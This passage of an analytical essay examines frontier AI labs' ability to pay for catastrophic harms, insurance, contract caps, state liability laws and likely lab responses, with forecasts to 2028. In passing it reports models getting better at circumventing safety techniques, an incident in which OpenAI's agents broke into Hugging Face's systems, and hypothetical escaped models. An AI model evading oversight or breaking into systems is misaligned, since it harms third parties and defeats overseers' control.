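Victims would also have to compete with Anthropic's suppliers for the company's money. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company has committed to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and that chip leases bring the total to as much as $750 billion. Anthropic must pay much of this even if it doesn't use the computers.

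Anthropic's customers have promised far less in return. Many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, and in June 2026 it had only about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver. If a disaster drove customers away, revenue could fall within weeks while the bills continued. Spread evenly over ten years, the $475 billion would come to about $4 billion a month. At that rate and with no revenue, Anthropic's cash would last less than three years, which is less time than many injury cases take to reach a verdict.

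If Anthropic went bankrupt, injured people would normally rank no higher than its suppliers. Suppose the cloud companies rented most of the computers Anthropic no longer used to someone else but still lost $200 billion, and Anthropic had its full $131 billion left. Victims of a $50 billion harm would receive about 52 cents on the dollar, and victims of a $1 trillion harm about 11 cents. So Anthropic can pay for a $50 billion harm if its business survives, but perhaps not if the accident ruins it.

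These commitments also make it more expensive to stop selling a model after a warning, because the company would owe the same amount for computers while earning less. Growth has given Anthropic more money to pay victims, but also fixed costs that could use up that money.

### What the owners would lose

Anthropic's owners could lose much more in a disaster than the victims would collect. If a $1 trillion disaster destroyed the whole business, victims might share $131 billion, but shareholders would lose the company's entire $1.75 trillion value. If the business survived intact, a court could make it pay the $1 trillion out of later profits, so in either case the owners would lose at least as much as the harm done.

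That supports the argument that a valuable company has more to lose, even for disasters it couldn't pay for. But it assumes that someone can trace the disaster to the lab, and that courts, regulators or customers then penalize the lab. It also relies on the first-day share price. At the March 2025 valuation of $61.5 billion, the most the owners could have lost was about 6% of a $1 trillion harm.

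The threat of ruin gives owners no financial reason to make an enormous disaster smaller. Suppose an emergency plan would cost $100 million and limit the damage from an escaped model to $2 trillion instead of $5 trillion. If the chance of an escape were 1%, the plan would save the public $30 billion on average but save the owners nothing, because they would lose everything either way.

### What Anthropic tells investors about catastrophe

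Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a concern that Anthropic says exists within the company too. Anthropic warns that autonomous systems might cause harm at scale without any human intervening. It also says that its models increasingly carry out its safety research and have become better at getting around some safety techniques, so it may become less able to measure whether they are behaving as intended.

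Anthropic says that the money any single insurer is willing to put at risk, and possibly even the total from all insurers, may not be enough to cover a catastrophic accident. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic adds that insurers may also lack the expertise. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) quotes the company's statement that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage".

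These warnings appear in the risk-factor section, where the company tells potential investors what could make its shares lose value. Disclosing these risks helps protect the company if investors later sue. Nearly any well-advised AI company would include such warnings. If 99% of careful labs and 95% of careless ones did so, a reader who began with even odds would be only 51% confident, after reading the warnings, that the lab was careful.

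A risk-factor section can also cover every risk to investors and still leave out most of the damage. Shareholders can't lose more than they paid for their shares, so whatever victims fail to collect is not a risk to investors. Chakravorti (2026) complains in the headline of *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the company says little about the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus to cover them.

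Anthropic says it may delay, restrict or cancel a release that needs more testing, and that this could hurt its competitive position, EconoTimes reports. An actual delay that reduced its sales would be better evidence of how it handles this trade-off than the warning is.

### Insurance in late 2026

Many insurers are trying to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American insurers, has issued three optional exclusions for generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content). *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) explains that the broadest removes cover for injuries, property damage and a group of other claims that includes defamation. The second removes cover for only that last group, and the third removes cover for injuries and property damage arising from products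 and finished work.

More than 60 insurers applied in 2026 to use AI exclusions, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS. But an insurer that gets approval might still not use the exclusions. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to. By November the exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, and most policyholders had not checked whether they were still covered, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

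Allen fears that companies will treat a lack of insurance almost like a ban on using AI. So far there is little sign of this in Anthropic's sales. A few specialist insurers sell AI cover, but they usually limit it to $25 million to $50 million per customer.

The labs' own insurance is small compared with what they could owe. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks. Dey (2025), summarising the story for Reuters, says that another person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower, and that Reuters could not verify the report. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) takes the $300 million figure from the same story, so it does not independently confirm it. OpenAI may have changed its cover since then. If the figure is right, the insurance would pay for 30% of a $1 billion harm but only 0.6% of a $50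 billion one.

In these accounts, Anthropic does not say how much insurance it has. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's insurance did not cover all of the $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that insuring its directors and officers is becoming more expensive.

Dey reports that both labs were considering using investors' money to settle claims. OpenAI had discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. Microsoft, Meta and Google already use captives for some risks. A captive keeps money for claims separate, so managers can't easily spend it on chips. But it doesn't increase the amount the group can pay unless it buys cover from outside insurers.

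### How contracts move the cost

A lab can also use contracts to pass liability to its customers. Allen quotes OpenAI's standard business terms, which cap what OpenAI owes a customer at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. He says Anthropic and other labs offer similar terms. If a hospital pays a lab $2 million a year under such terms, and patients win $30 million from the hospital after the model gives bad advice, the hospital can recover at most $2 million from the lab.

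If every customer had such a limit, a fault that harmed all of them at once would cost the lab no more than a year's revenue under those contracts. For Anthropic, that would have been about $35 billion for the year to September 2026, well below the cash it held. The limit rises automatically as a lab grows, but so does the number of businesses that might claim.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google make an exception for copyright. They give business customers an indemnity, a promise to pay if someone sues the customer over intellectual property. Sellers reports that some of Anthropic's indemnities have no upper limit. According to Allen, the labs' standard indemnities do not cover deaths, injuries, discrimination, fraud or cyberattacks.

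A company that deploys a model also has its own legal duties. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay a passenger C$812 after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about a discount, and did not let the airline blame the chatbot. A large company can test the model, supervise it or buy from a different lab. But Allen reports that even large buyers accept terms they would refuse from other suppliers, because there are so few frontier labs. A small business may go bankrupt and leave injured customers without compensation.

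Terms of service protect a lab less well against ordinary users, since American courts may refuse to enforce a limit on damages when a consumer is physically injured. They don't bind anyone who hasn't agreed to them. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, so it faced no contractual limit on what it could claim but also had no contractual promise to enforce. Allen reports that Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power for community defences, and that OpenAI had not agreed.

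### When insurers can make a lab safer

An insurer charges more than the average loss because it must be able to pay a large claim in full. Suppose a lab wants $50 billion of cover against an accident with a 0.1% chance of happening each year. The average loss is $50 million a year. But investors have to keep $50 billion available, and if they want an extra 2% a year for the risk, the premium comes to about $1.05 billion a year. Anthropic could afford that, at 1.3% of its October run rate, but it would have difficulty finding insurers willing to put $50 billion at risk.

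Insurers need much less money in reserve for losses that rarely happen together, such as house fires. But Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted by Allen, worries that a single mistake by an AI company could cause 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. Insurers also have little past data, and the labs restrict access to some of their strongest models, so insurers can't easily tell a careful lab from a careless one.

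If insurers could tell how careful a lab is, they might make labs safer. Trout lists tools they can use, such as charging careful customers less, making customers pay part of each claim, inspecting them, and refusing to insure the worst. Being insured also gives customers less reason to take care, so insurance reduces accidents only when these tools more than make up for that.

Trout expects the benefit to be greatest for catastrophes that hurt outsiders. The insurer must also be able to afford expert inspectors and have no competing insurer offering easier terms. Trout therefore favours a single specialised insurer, ideally one that the labs own together. Each lab would then help pay for the others' accidents and have a reason to want them inspected, although the labs might not welcome inspectors who saw every lab's secrets. Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to appear unless lawmakers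 intervene.

Insurers have a mixed record of improving safety in other industries. Car insurers set up an American institute whose crash tests have influenced vehicle design for decades. Cyber insurance was much less successful, according to a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff that Allen describes. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, required little security from their customers, and may have encouraged more attacks by reimbursing ransoms.

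Insurance could also correct a bias among the fastest-growing labs. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that the most successful developers are probably those that most underestimate the danger. A premium based on a more cautious estimate would make them pay for the risk now. That would help most if labs resemble the fast-growing banks whose managers seem to have been too optimistic about their loans.

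### The nuclear model

The US faced a similar problem when it wanted private companies to run nuclear power stations. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) explains that under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, operators are strictly liable for accidents, private insurance pays first, and the federal government backs the system. Liability is also exclusive, so the operator's cover pays even if a supplier was at fault. Under an AI equivalent, claims over a catastrophe would go to the lab, whatever its contracts with customers said.

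The act caps liability at the most insurance the industry can get, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025). Each American reactor site has $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors must contribute, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. That sum would pay for less than a third of a $50 billion AI accident.

Trout answers the worry that a cap on liability would invite carelessness by pointing out that no company can pay more than it has. In Japan, for example, the law set no limit on what the owner of the Fukushima power station could owe for the 2011 accident, but the company couldn't pay and the state had to take control of it. Trout would set the cap for AI well above what a lab could pay and require insurance, since premiums without a cap would be unaffordable. He thinks a cap far above $200 billion would do little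 to make labs more careful and would mainly make them scale back their work.

Nuclear insurers employ engineers to inspect plants, and the plants' operators also run their own inspection body. When managers at one company ignored warnings, that body took the warnings to the company's board and the regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

Allen doubts that the system would transfer easily. The US has about a hundred reactors in known places under a single regulator, whereas one faulty model could cause losses in thousands of businesses. Officials would have to decide which losses came from the same accident, and insurers might dispute whether AI had caused them. Still, only a handful of labs train the most capable models, so the companies to insure and inspect would be easy to find.

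### What growth has changed

A $50 billion harm would have equalled about four fifths of Anthropic's value in March 2025. The company can now pay that much from its cash if its business survives, and it can pay $1 billion in almost any circumstances. Despite its growth, it still could not pay $1 trillion after a disaster that also drove away its customers, though its owners now have far more to lose from one. Damages could not be collected at all after human extinction, because no one would be left to claim them.

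OpenAI's position is harder to judge because it publishes less. Semafor reports that it had raised $60 billion by October 2025, but outsiders don't know how much of that it still has. It could almost certainly pay $1 billion, but $50 billion might take most of its money or be more than it has. Google and Meta could probably pay $50 billion over a few years from their advertising profits. Those profits were already large before the AI boom, so growth in AI sales has made much less difference to what they can pay.

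## How labs would probably respond to stricter liability

AI labs already face lawsuits under long-standing American negligence and product liability law. Three states have also passed laws specifically for frontier models, but the fines are tiny compared with a large lab's revenue. Lawmakers could make liability much stricter in several ways, but not all of them would lead labs to make their models safer.

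### The law in December 2026

Injury suits in the US rest mostly on state law. Product liability for dangerous designs is often close to negligence, despite its reputation for being strict. The policy writer Dean Ball explains in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that the American Law Institute, whose guidance judges often follow, began in 1998 to weigh a design's risks against its usefulness. A lab sued over a chatbot's design might therefore win by showing that a safer design would have been much less useful.

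A lab can't safely defend itself by saying that its rivals skip the same tests. *Catastrophic Liability* cites a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat owner negligent for having no working radio, even though many tugboats had none, because a radio cost far less than the cargo it could have saved. A court might similarly use a voluntary safety standard as evidence of what a careful lab would do.

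The state laws apply mainly to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which must publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

| Law | Maximum fine | Start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | $1m per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones | January 2027; safety plans and outside audits from 2028 |

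At Anthropic's pace in the third quarter of 2026, $1 million is about eight minutes of revenue. New York originally set its limits at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California's bill also began with a $10 million maximum, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

Only state attorneys general can enforce these laws (MultiState, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*), so injured people can't sue under them. California can fine a lab for breaking its own safety plan (Counsel Stack, *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15*, 2025), which gives labs a reason to follow their plans but also to commit to less in them.

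Congress could override the state laws. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). But an executive order can't repeal a state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal from June that would override state laws for three years. A Senate draft would also give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, in addition to overriding state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

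Other proposals would make labs easier to sue. The AI LEAD Act would let individuals and attorneys general sue in federal court over harm caused by AI, according to National Law Review. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has drafted another bill with a similar aim. As of early December 2026, none of these proposals appears to have become law.

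The European Union is about to go further than the American states. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes companies pay for injuries caused by defects even if they took reasonable care. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, though some may be late. It covers products put on the market after that date. Victims must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but courts can presume either in some cases where the technology makes it too hard to prove. Axios expects the directive to make it easier to claim compensation for harm from commercial AI software. The EU dropped a separate directive on AI liability in 2025.

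### Strict liability

Under strict liability, p in the decision rule becomes the chance that the lab causes harm, whether or not it was careless. This gives the lab a reason to take precautions that no court would have required.

Suppose a lab already tests its model as thoroughly as a court would expect, but still has a 3% chance of causing a $1 billion accident. A new kind of monitoring would reduce the chance to 1%. Under negligence, the lab owes nothing for the accident either way, so the monitoring saves it no money. Under strict liability, the monitoring saves it $20 million on average.

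In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, the law professor argues that governments don't know which precautions would make advanced AI safe, so the law should make labs pay for the harm they cause and let them work out how to prevent it. He wants courts to treat building and releasing advanced AI as "abnormally dangerous", a category that already carries strict liability. He also wants any new federal rules to state explicitly that they preserve people's right to sue.

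Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, prefers a negligence rule because it gives more weight to benefits to other people. Suppose a model earns its maker $10 million, speeds up medical research worth $1 billion to patients, and causes $50 million of damage in accidents. A strictly liable lab would lose $40 million by selling the model and would probably withdraw it, though the public would be far better off with it.

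### Punitive damages for disasters that didn't happen

Ordinary damages can't fully deter a disaster that would bankrupt the lab or leave nobody alive to sue. Weil proposes making labs pay extra for smaller accidents that could have been much worse.

He imagines an AI system that does limited harm but could have done far more. The chance that it would kill a million people was 0.01%, and the chance that it would wipe out humanity was 0.0001%. With a world population of 8 billion, the first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths and the second to 8,000. At the US transport officials' figure of $13 million per death, the lab would owe about $105 billion on top of compensation for the actual harm.

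This raises L in the decision rule for accidents small enough to reach a court. Weil would apply most of the extra damages to the kinds of accident whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely.

The sum also has to reflect how often such an accident occurs:

punitive damages = average harm from uninsurable disasters ÷ chance of a smaller accident that leads to a lawsuit

If the system had only a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident, the award would have to be ten times larger, or more than $1 trillion, for the lab to face the full cost on average. Few companies could pay that, so the proposal works best for dangers that usually cause a smaller accident first.

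Current law would not allow most of this, because American courts generally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness and rarely let them reach ten times the compensation. If the accident in Weil's example did $1 billion of damage, his award would be about 105 times that amount.

Juries would also have to estimate the chance of human extinction. An expert estimate of one in 1,000 would justify an award roughly a thousand times larger than Weil's figures do. Weil replies that juries need only be right on average, because a lab decides what to do before it knows which jury it will get. That is reasonable if the juries' errors cancel out, but it is hard to check whether they do with so few cases.

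### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require labs to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for models that have more dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. A lab that must buy insurance can't ignore potential harm just because the damages would exceed what it could pay, and it pays premiums now instead of damages years later.

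In the earlier example, a lab skipped $4 million of testing that would have reduced its expected liability in eight years by $8 million. At a discount rate of 10%, that reduction was worth only $3.7 million today. An insurer that earned 4% a year on its premiums would value the same reduction at about $5.8 million. If the insurer passed that saving on through a lower premium, the lab would do the testing.

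That works only if insurers can check the testing and are willing to sell the cover. Weil says existing policies stop at around $10 billion. A law that required $50 billion of cover might therefore act as a ban on new models, unless the labs pooled their money or the government backed the scheme. Ball warns of a repeat of the 1980s, when uncertainty about lawsuits made insurance unaffordable or unavailable for many vaccine makers, aircraft makers and day-care providers.

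### Fines that grow with revenue

A revenue-linked fine makes L a percentage of the lab's sales. The EU's AI Act already allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue for developers of general-purpose models. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue pace, a 3% fine would be about $2 billion, roughly 2,000 times California's maximum fine for one violation.

Suppose two labs each have revenue running at $50 billion a year, but one is growing by 20% a year and the other is doubling every year. If either lab held back a new model for a month of testing, its revenue would stay a month behind for a year and then catch up. If each lab keeps a quarter of every extra dollar as profit, the delay would cost the slower-growing lab about $200 million and the faster-growing one about $1 billion.

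Each lab might also have to pay a penalty in three years. The penalty would be $5 billion under a fixed cap, or 10% of the lab's revenue at the time of payment under a revenue-linked rule. At today's revenue, both would come to $5 billion. The managers discount future payments at 10% a year.

| | Growing 20% a year | Doubling every year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of a month's delay | $0.2bn | $1bn |
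| Fixed $5bn penalty, today's value | $3.8bn | $3.8bn |
| Fall in the chance of liability that justifies the delay | 5 points | 27 points |
| Revenue-linked penalty, sum owed in three years | $8.6bn | $40bn |
| Revenue-linked penalty, today's value | $6.5bn | $30bn |
| Fall in the chance of liability that justifies the delay | 3 points | 3 points |

With a fixed penalty, the faster-growing lab needs about five times as large a reduction in risk as the slower one before it will wait. If the penalty is linked to revenue, the two labs need almost the same reduction. But if the faster lab's growth stopped after a year, it would owe only $10 billion and would need a 13-point reduction before it would wait.

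It also matters which revenue the law counts. If it used revenue in the year of the violation, both labs would owe $5 billion and the fast-growing lab would again have much less reason to wait. A lab might put a risky model in a small subsidiary, unless the law counted the whole group's revenue.

The main weakness of such fines is that revenue is a poor measure of harm. A large lab that filed a report late could owe more than a small one whose model injured hundreds of people. A regulator would need discretion to set much lower fines for minor violations, and labs would then spend heavily arguing that their own violations were minor.

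### Immunity for meeting a standard

Lawmakers could offer labs protection from lawsuits if they meet a safety standard, instead of raising the penalty. Ball (2025) proposes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify labs that volunteer. Certified labs would be protected from injury claims over customers' misuse of their models. They could apparently still be sued if their own agents escaped from a test and attacked someone.

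A lab that meets the legal standard has a close to zero chance of being held liable for the claims the standard covers. Suppose compliance costs $50 million and removes a 5% chance of owing $5 billion. The lab avoids $250 million in expected liability, so it complies. But if spending another $10 million on precautions the standard doesn't require would prevent $100 million of harm to the public, the lab has no financial reason to do so.

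The result therefore depends on how good the standard is. Specialists could update it faster than courts can decide cases, and Ball wants several certifying bodies to compete so that people can compare their methods. Competition could also lead certifiers to offer lenient terms, because labs would choose their own certifier. Ball includes safeguards against this, but the government would have to notice a lax certifier before an accident happened.

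### Ball's case against governing by lawsuit

Ball objects that American courts award very different sums for similar injuries, and that so few cases reach trial that judges rarely establish the facts or set precedents. He adds that only about half of the money paid out reaches victims, compared with about 85% under the government's compensation scheme for vaccine injuries.

Victims receive only a small share of the money defendants pay. That is a good argument for a compensation fund, but it doesn't weaken deterrence, because the lab pays the full amount either way. Uneven awards matter less to a company that cares only about the average payout, although they make that average hard to estimate. The shortage of trials is a more serious problem for AI. Character.AI and Google settled on secret terms, so other labs learned little about how much they might have to pay for similar harm.

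Juries also judge a company's care years after the event. Fathom, where Ball is a fellow, sympathises with a juror who must decide whether the tests a lab chose ten years earlier were reasonable in a young and fast-changing field. Strict liability would avoid much of this problem, because the jury wouldn't have to decide whether the lab was careless.

Ball thinks liability alone is a weak deterrent against catastrophes, because managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme costs. He prefers technical standards or a shared insurance scheme like the nuclear industry's. He suggests handling everyday business risks through contracts, perhaps negotiated by AI systems, that set out who pays for what. But a person whose bank account is emptied by someone else's AI agent has no contract with the lab.

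Ball doesn't think labs are safe from liability under the current rules either. Judges created much of modern product liability law without legislation, and they could extend it to AI the same way.

### What the labs have said about liability bills

In 2024 the labs disagreed over SB 1047, a California bill that would have let the state sue developers over catastrophes. OpenAI, Google and Meta objected to it, while Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported it. Anthropic first asked lawmakers to drop most penalties that could apply before any harm occurred and to rely on liability after a disaster. It later said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed the bill. Anthropic's request fits the cost-of-delay argument, since the threat of a later lawsuit doesn't delay a release. Anthropic may also have believed the state didn't yet know which precautions to require.

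The clearest recent disagreement was over SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion of property damage. According to Quartz (2026), even a careless developer would have qualified if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

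OpenAI supported the Illinois bill, which included a liability shield. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). In May, after public criticism, OpenAI told the state's senators that it did not support the shield. It said it had testified in favour of the bill for other reasons and had been "silent" on that part (Miller, 2026, *It’s just a bill*). OpenAI's first position is evidence that it was at least willing to accept the shield, and its retreat shows that publicity can make it harder for labs to lobby for immunity.

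Growth doesn't explain the disagreement well, because Anthropic was growing faster and took the stricter position. Anthropic markets itself as the careful lab, and experts told Munis that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass, so Anthropic risked little by opposing it.

Anthropic also backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe distress. That is better evidence that a lab would accept more liability, but the rule would have cost Anthropic much less than it would have cost OpenAI, because Anthropic doesn't allow children to use Claude.

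SB 3261 became SB 315, which both companies endorsed. The final law creates no private right to sue, and the summary in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) mentions no liability for harm to children. Both labs therefore gave up little by supporting it, although its yearly audits are a real burden. In its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), NetChoice, a trade association whose members have included Google and Meta, called the audit requirement impossible to meet.

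### How labs would respond to each change

The table gives the author's estimates of how strongly a typical frontier lab would respond, compared with its behaviour under current American law.

| Change | More care | Later release | Less use in risky fields | Shifting liability to others | Lobbying | Writing less down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict liability | Moderate | Weak | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weak |
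| Punitive damages for uninsurable risk | Strong | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Compulsory insurance | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Weak | Moderate | Weak |
| Revenue-linked fines | Moderate | Moderate | Weak | Weak | Strong | Moderate |
| Immunity for meeting a standard | Strong up to the standard | Weak | None | Weak | Strong | Weak |

Labs would probably take more care mainly by adding filters, monitoring and age checks, since they have often done so within weeks of a lawsuit. Some might instead spend money on preparing to survive claims, as the chemical companies in Gormley and Matsa's study did when they bought unrelated businesses.

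A lab can leave a risky field without delaying its main model. Ball expects AI companies to share less risk with a hospital than with a florist, and strict liability would widen that gap. A lab might stop selling medical advice to the public but keep selling coding tools. This would reduce its liability, but some patients would lose better advice than they could get elsewhere.

Labs would also ask business customers to pay for more of the harm. This works less well when the customer can't afford its share. Weil explains that in most states a victim can collect the full award from any one of the companies responsible, which must then recover the others' shares. A lab would therefore prefer large, well-insured customers. A regulator's fine would be harder to pass on, because it punishes the lab's own conduct.

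How stricter liability would affect what labs put in writing depends on what a plaintiff has to prove. In a negligence case, a memo warning of a danger can seriously damage the lab's defence. Under strict liability, the plaintiff doesn't need the memo to win compensation, so the lab has less reason to avoid writing it. The punitive damages Weil proposes would restore that reason, because the award would depend on the risk the lab should have recognised at the time.

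Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls liability "actively perverse" in some respects, since society relies heavily on the labs themselves to discover the dangers of their models. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that good records protect responsible companies by showing they took care. A lab might respond to both incentives by thoroughly documenting the tests it passed and discussing failed tests by phone to avoid a written record. The Illinois law should make this harder, because it requires outside audits and an anonymous way for employees to report problems.

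### Where the three views disagree

The three views disagree most about whether stricter liability would delay releases. If delay is too expensive for fast-growing labs, they will pay for almost any precaution except waiting, unless the penalty grows with their revenue. If valuable companies are careful because they have more to lose, the most valuable labs should be the most willing to wait, at least when they risk a ban or a scandal. If rivalry matters most, labs will rarely wait unless the law makes all of them wait.

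The two views also differ on compulsory insurance. If companies are more careful when they have more to lose, insurance should make the most difference at a poor lab and very little at Google, which can already pay for most accidents. On the rivalry view, insurance would help at every lab if insurers could refuse to cover any lab that hadn't finished its tests.

If labs take legal risks mainly because they don't know what the law requires, a clear ruling should change their behaviour even when the penalty is small. The state laws will test this, because their fines are too small to matter much but their reporting duties are fairly specific.

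All three views imply that labs would lobby, because lobbying is cheap for a large lab whatever its motive. The views are little help in predicting how much a lab would put in writing, which probably depends more on its lawyers than on its growth.

### Forecasts to December 2028

The probabilities below are the author's rough estimates. "Slower growth" means that the labs' revenue rises by about 20% a year.

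| Forecast | Probability | What would count against it | With slower growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If a US jury awards $100m or more against a lab over an injured user, the lab adds a safeguard within 90 days | 85% | Such a verdict, then 90 days without a new safeguard | 85% |
| No frontier lab delays a major model by a month or more mainly because of liability | 85% | A filing, internal document or executive's testimony that shows such a delay | 75% |
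| A frontier lab withholds or restricts a medical, legal or children's feature somewhere and cites liability | 55% | No such restriction by December 2028 | 65% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms still limit what they owe customers over injuries | 90% | Either company removes the limit | 80% |
| A frontier lab publicly supports limits on its own liability in return for meeting a safety standard | 70% | No lab does so by December 2028 | 70% |
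| No evidence emerges that a frontier lab told staff to record fewer safety problems because of lawsuits | 60% | A court record or a credible whistleblower shows that it did | 60% |
| A frontier lab supports a compulsory waiting period for all labs, but none adopts one alone | 60% | A lab adopts one alone, or none supports a shared one | 55% |

Slower revenue growth makes labs more likely to delay a release over liability, because they lose less revenue for each month they wait. It also makes them more likely to leave risky fields, because they would give up fewer future sales. Labs might offer businesses more generous contracts if they had to compete harder for customers. Slower growth should have the least effect on cheap safeguards, lobbying and record-keeping, because none of these delays a release.

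The forecast about records concerns what outsiders will learn. The author thinks it more likely than not that at least one lab will discourage staff from writing down some safety problems, but a careful instruction may leave little evidence, and a court may never order the lab to hand it over.

The forecast about delay assumes that the law stays roughly as it is. If Congress made labs strictly liable for catastrophes, the estimated chance of a delay caused mainly by liability would rise from 15% to about 25%, or 35% with slower growth. If labs instead had to buy insurance before each release, the estimate would be about 50% at either growth rate, because a lab without cover would have to delay. Two major releases on schedule under either law would be evidence against these higher estimates.

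These changes are unlikely soon. The author's rough estimates of the chance that Congress or any state enacts each one for frontier models by December 2028 are 10% for strict liability, 3% for Weil's punitive damages, 10% for compulsory insurance, 15% for revenue-linked fines and 25% for immunity in return for meeting a standard. If lawmakers enacted two or more of the first four, these estimates would look much too low. Slower growth would probably change them little, but a deadly accident could raise the first four several-fold.

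Europe will provide evidence sooner, because its new product liability rules apply to every lab that sells there. If labs start releasing new models in Europe a month or more later than in the US, and cite liability as the reason in their documents, the forecast about delay will be wrong. A longer gap without such documents would be harder to interpret, since labs must also comply with Europe's privacy law and the AI Act.
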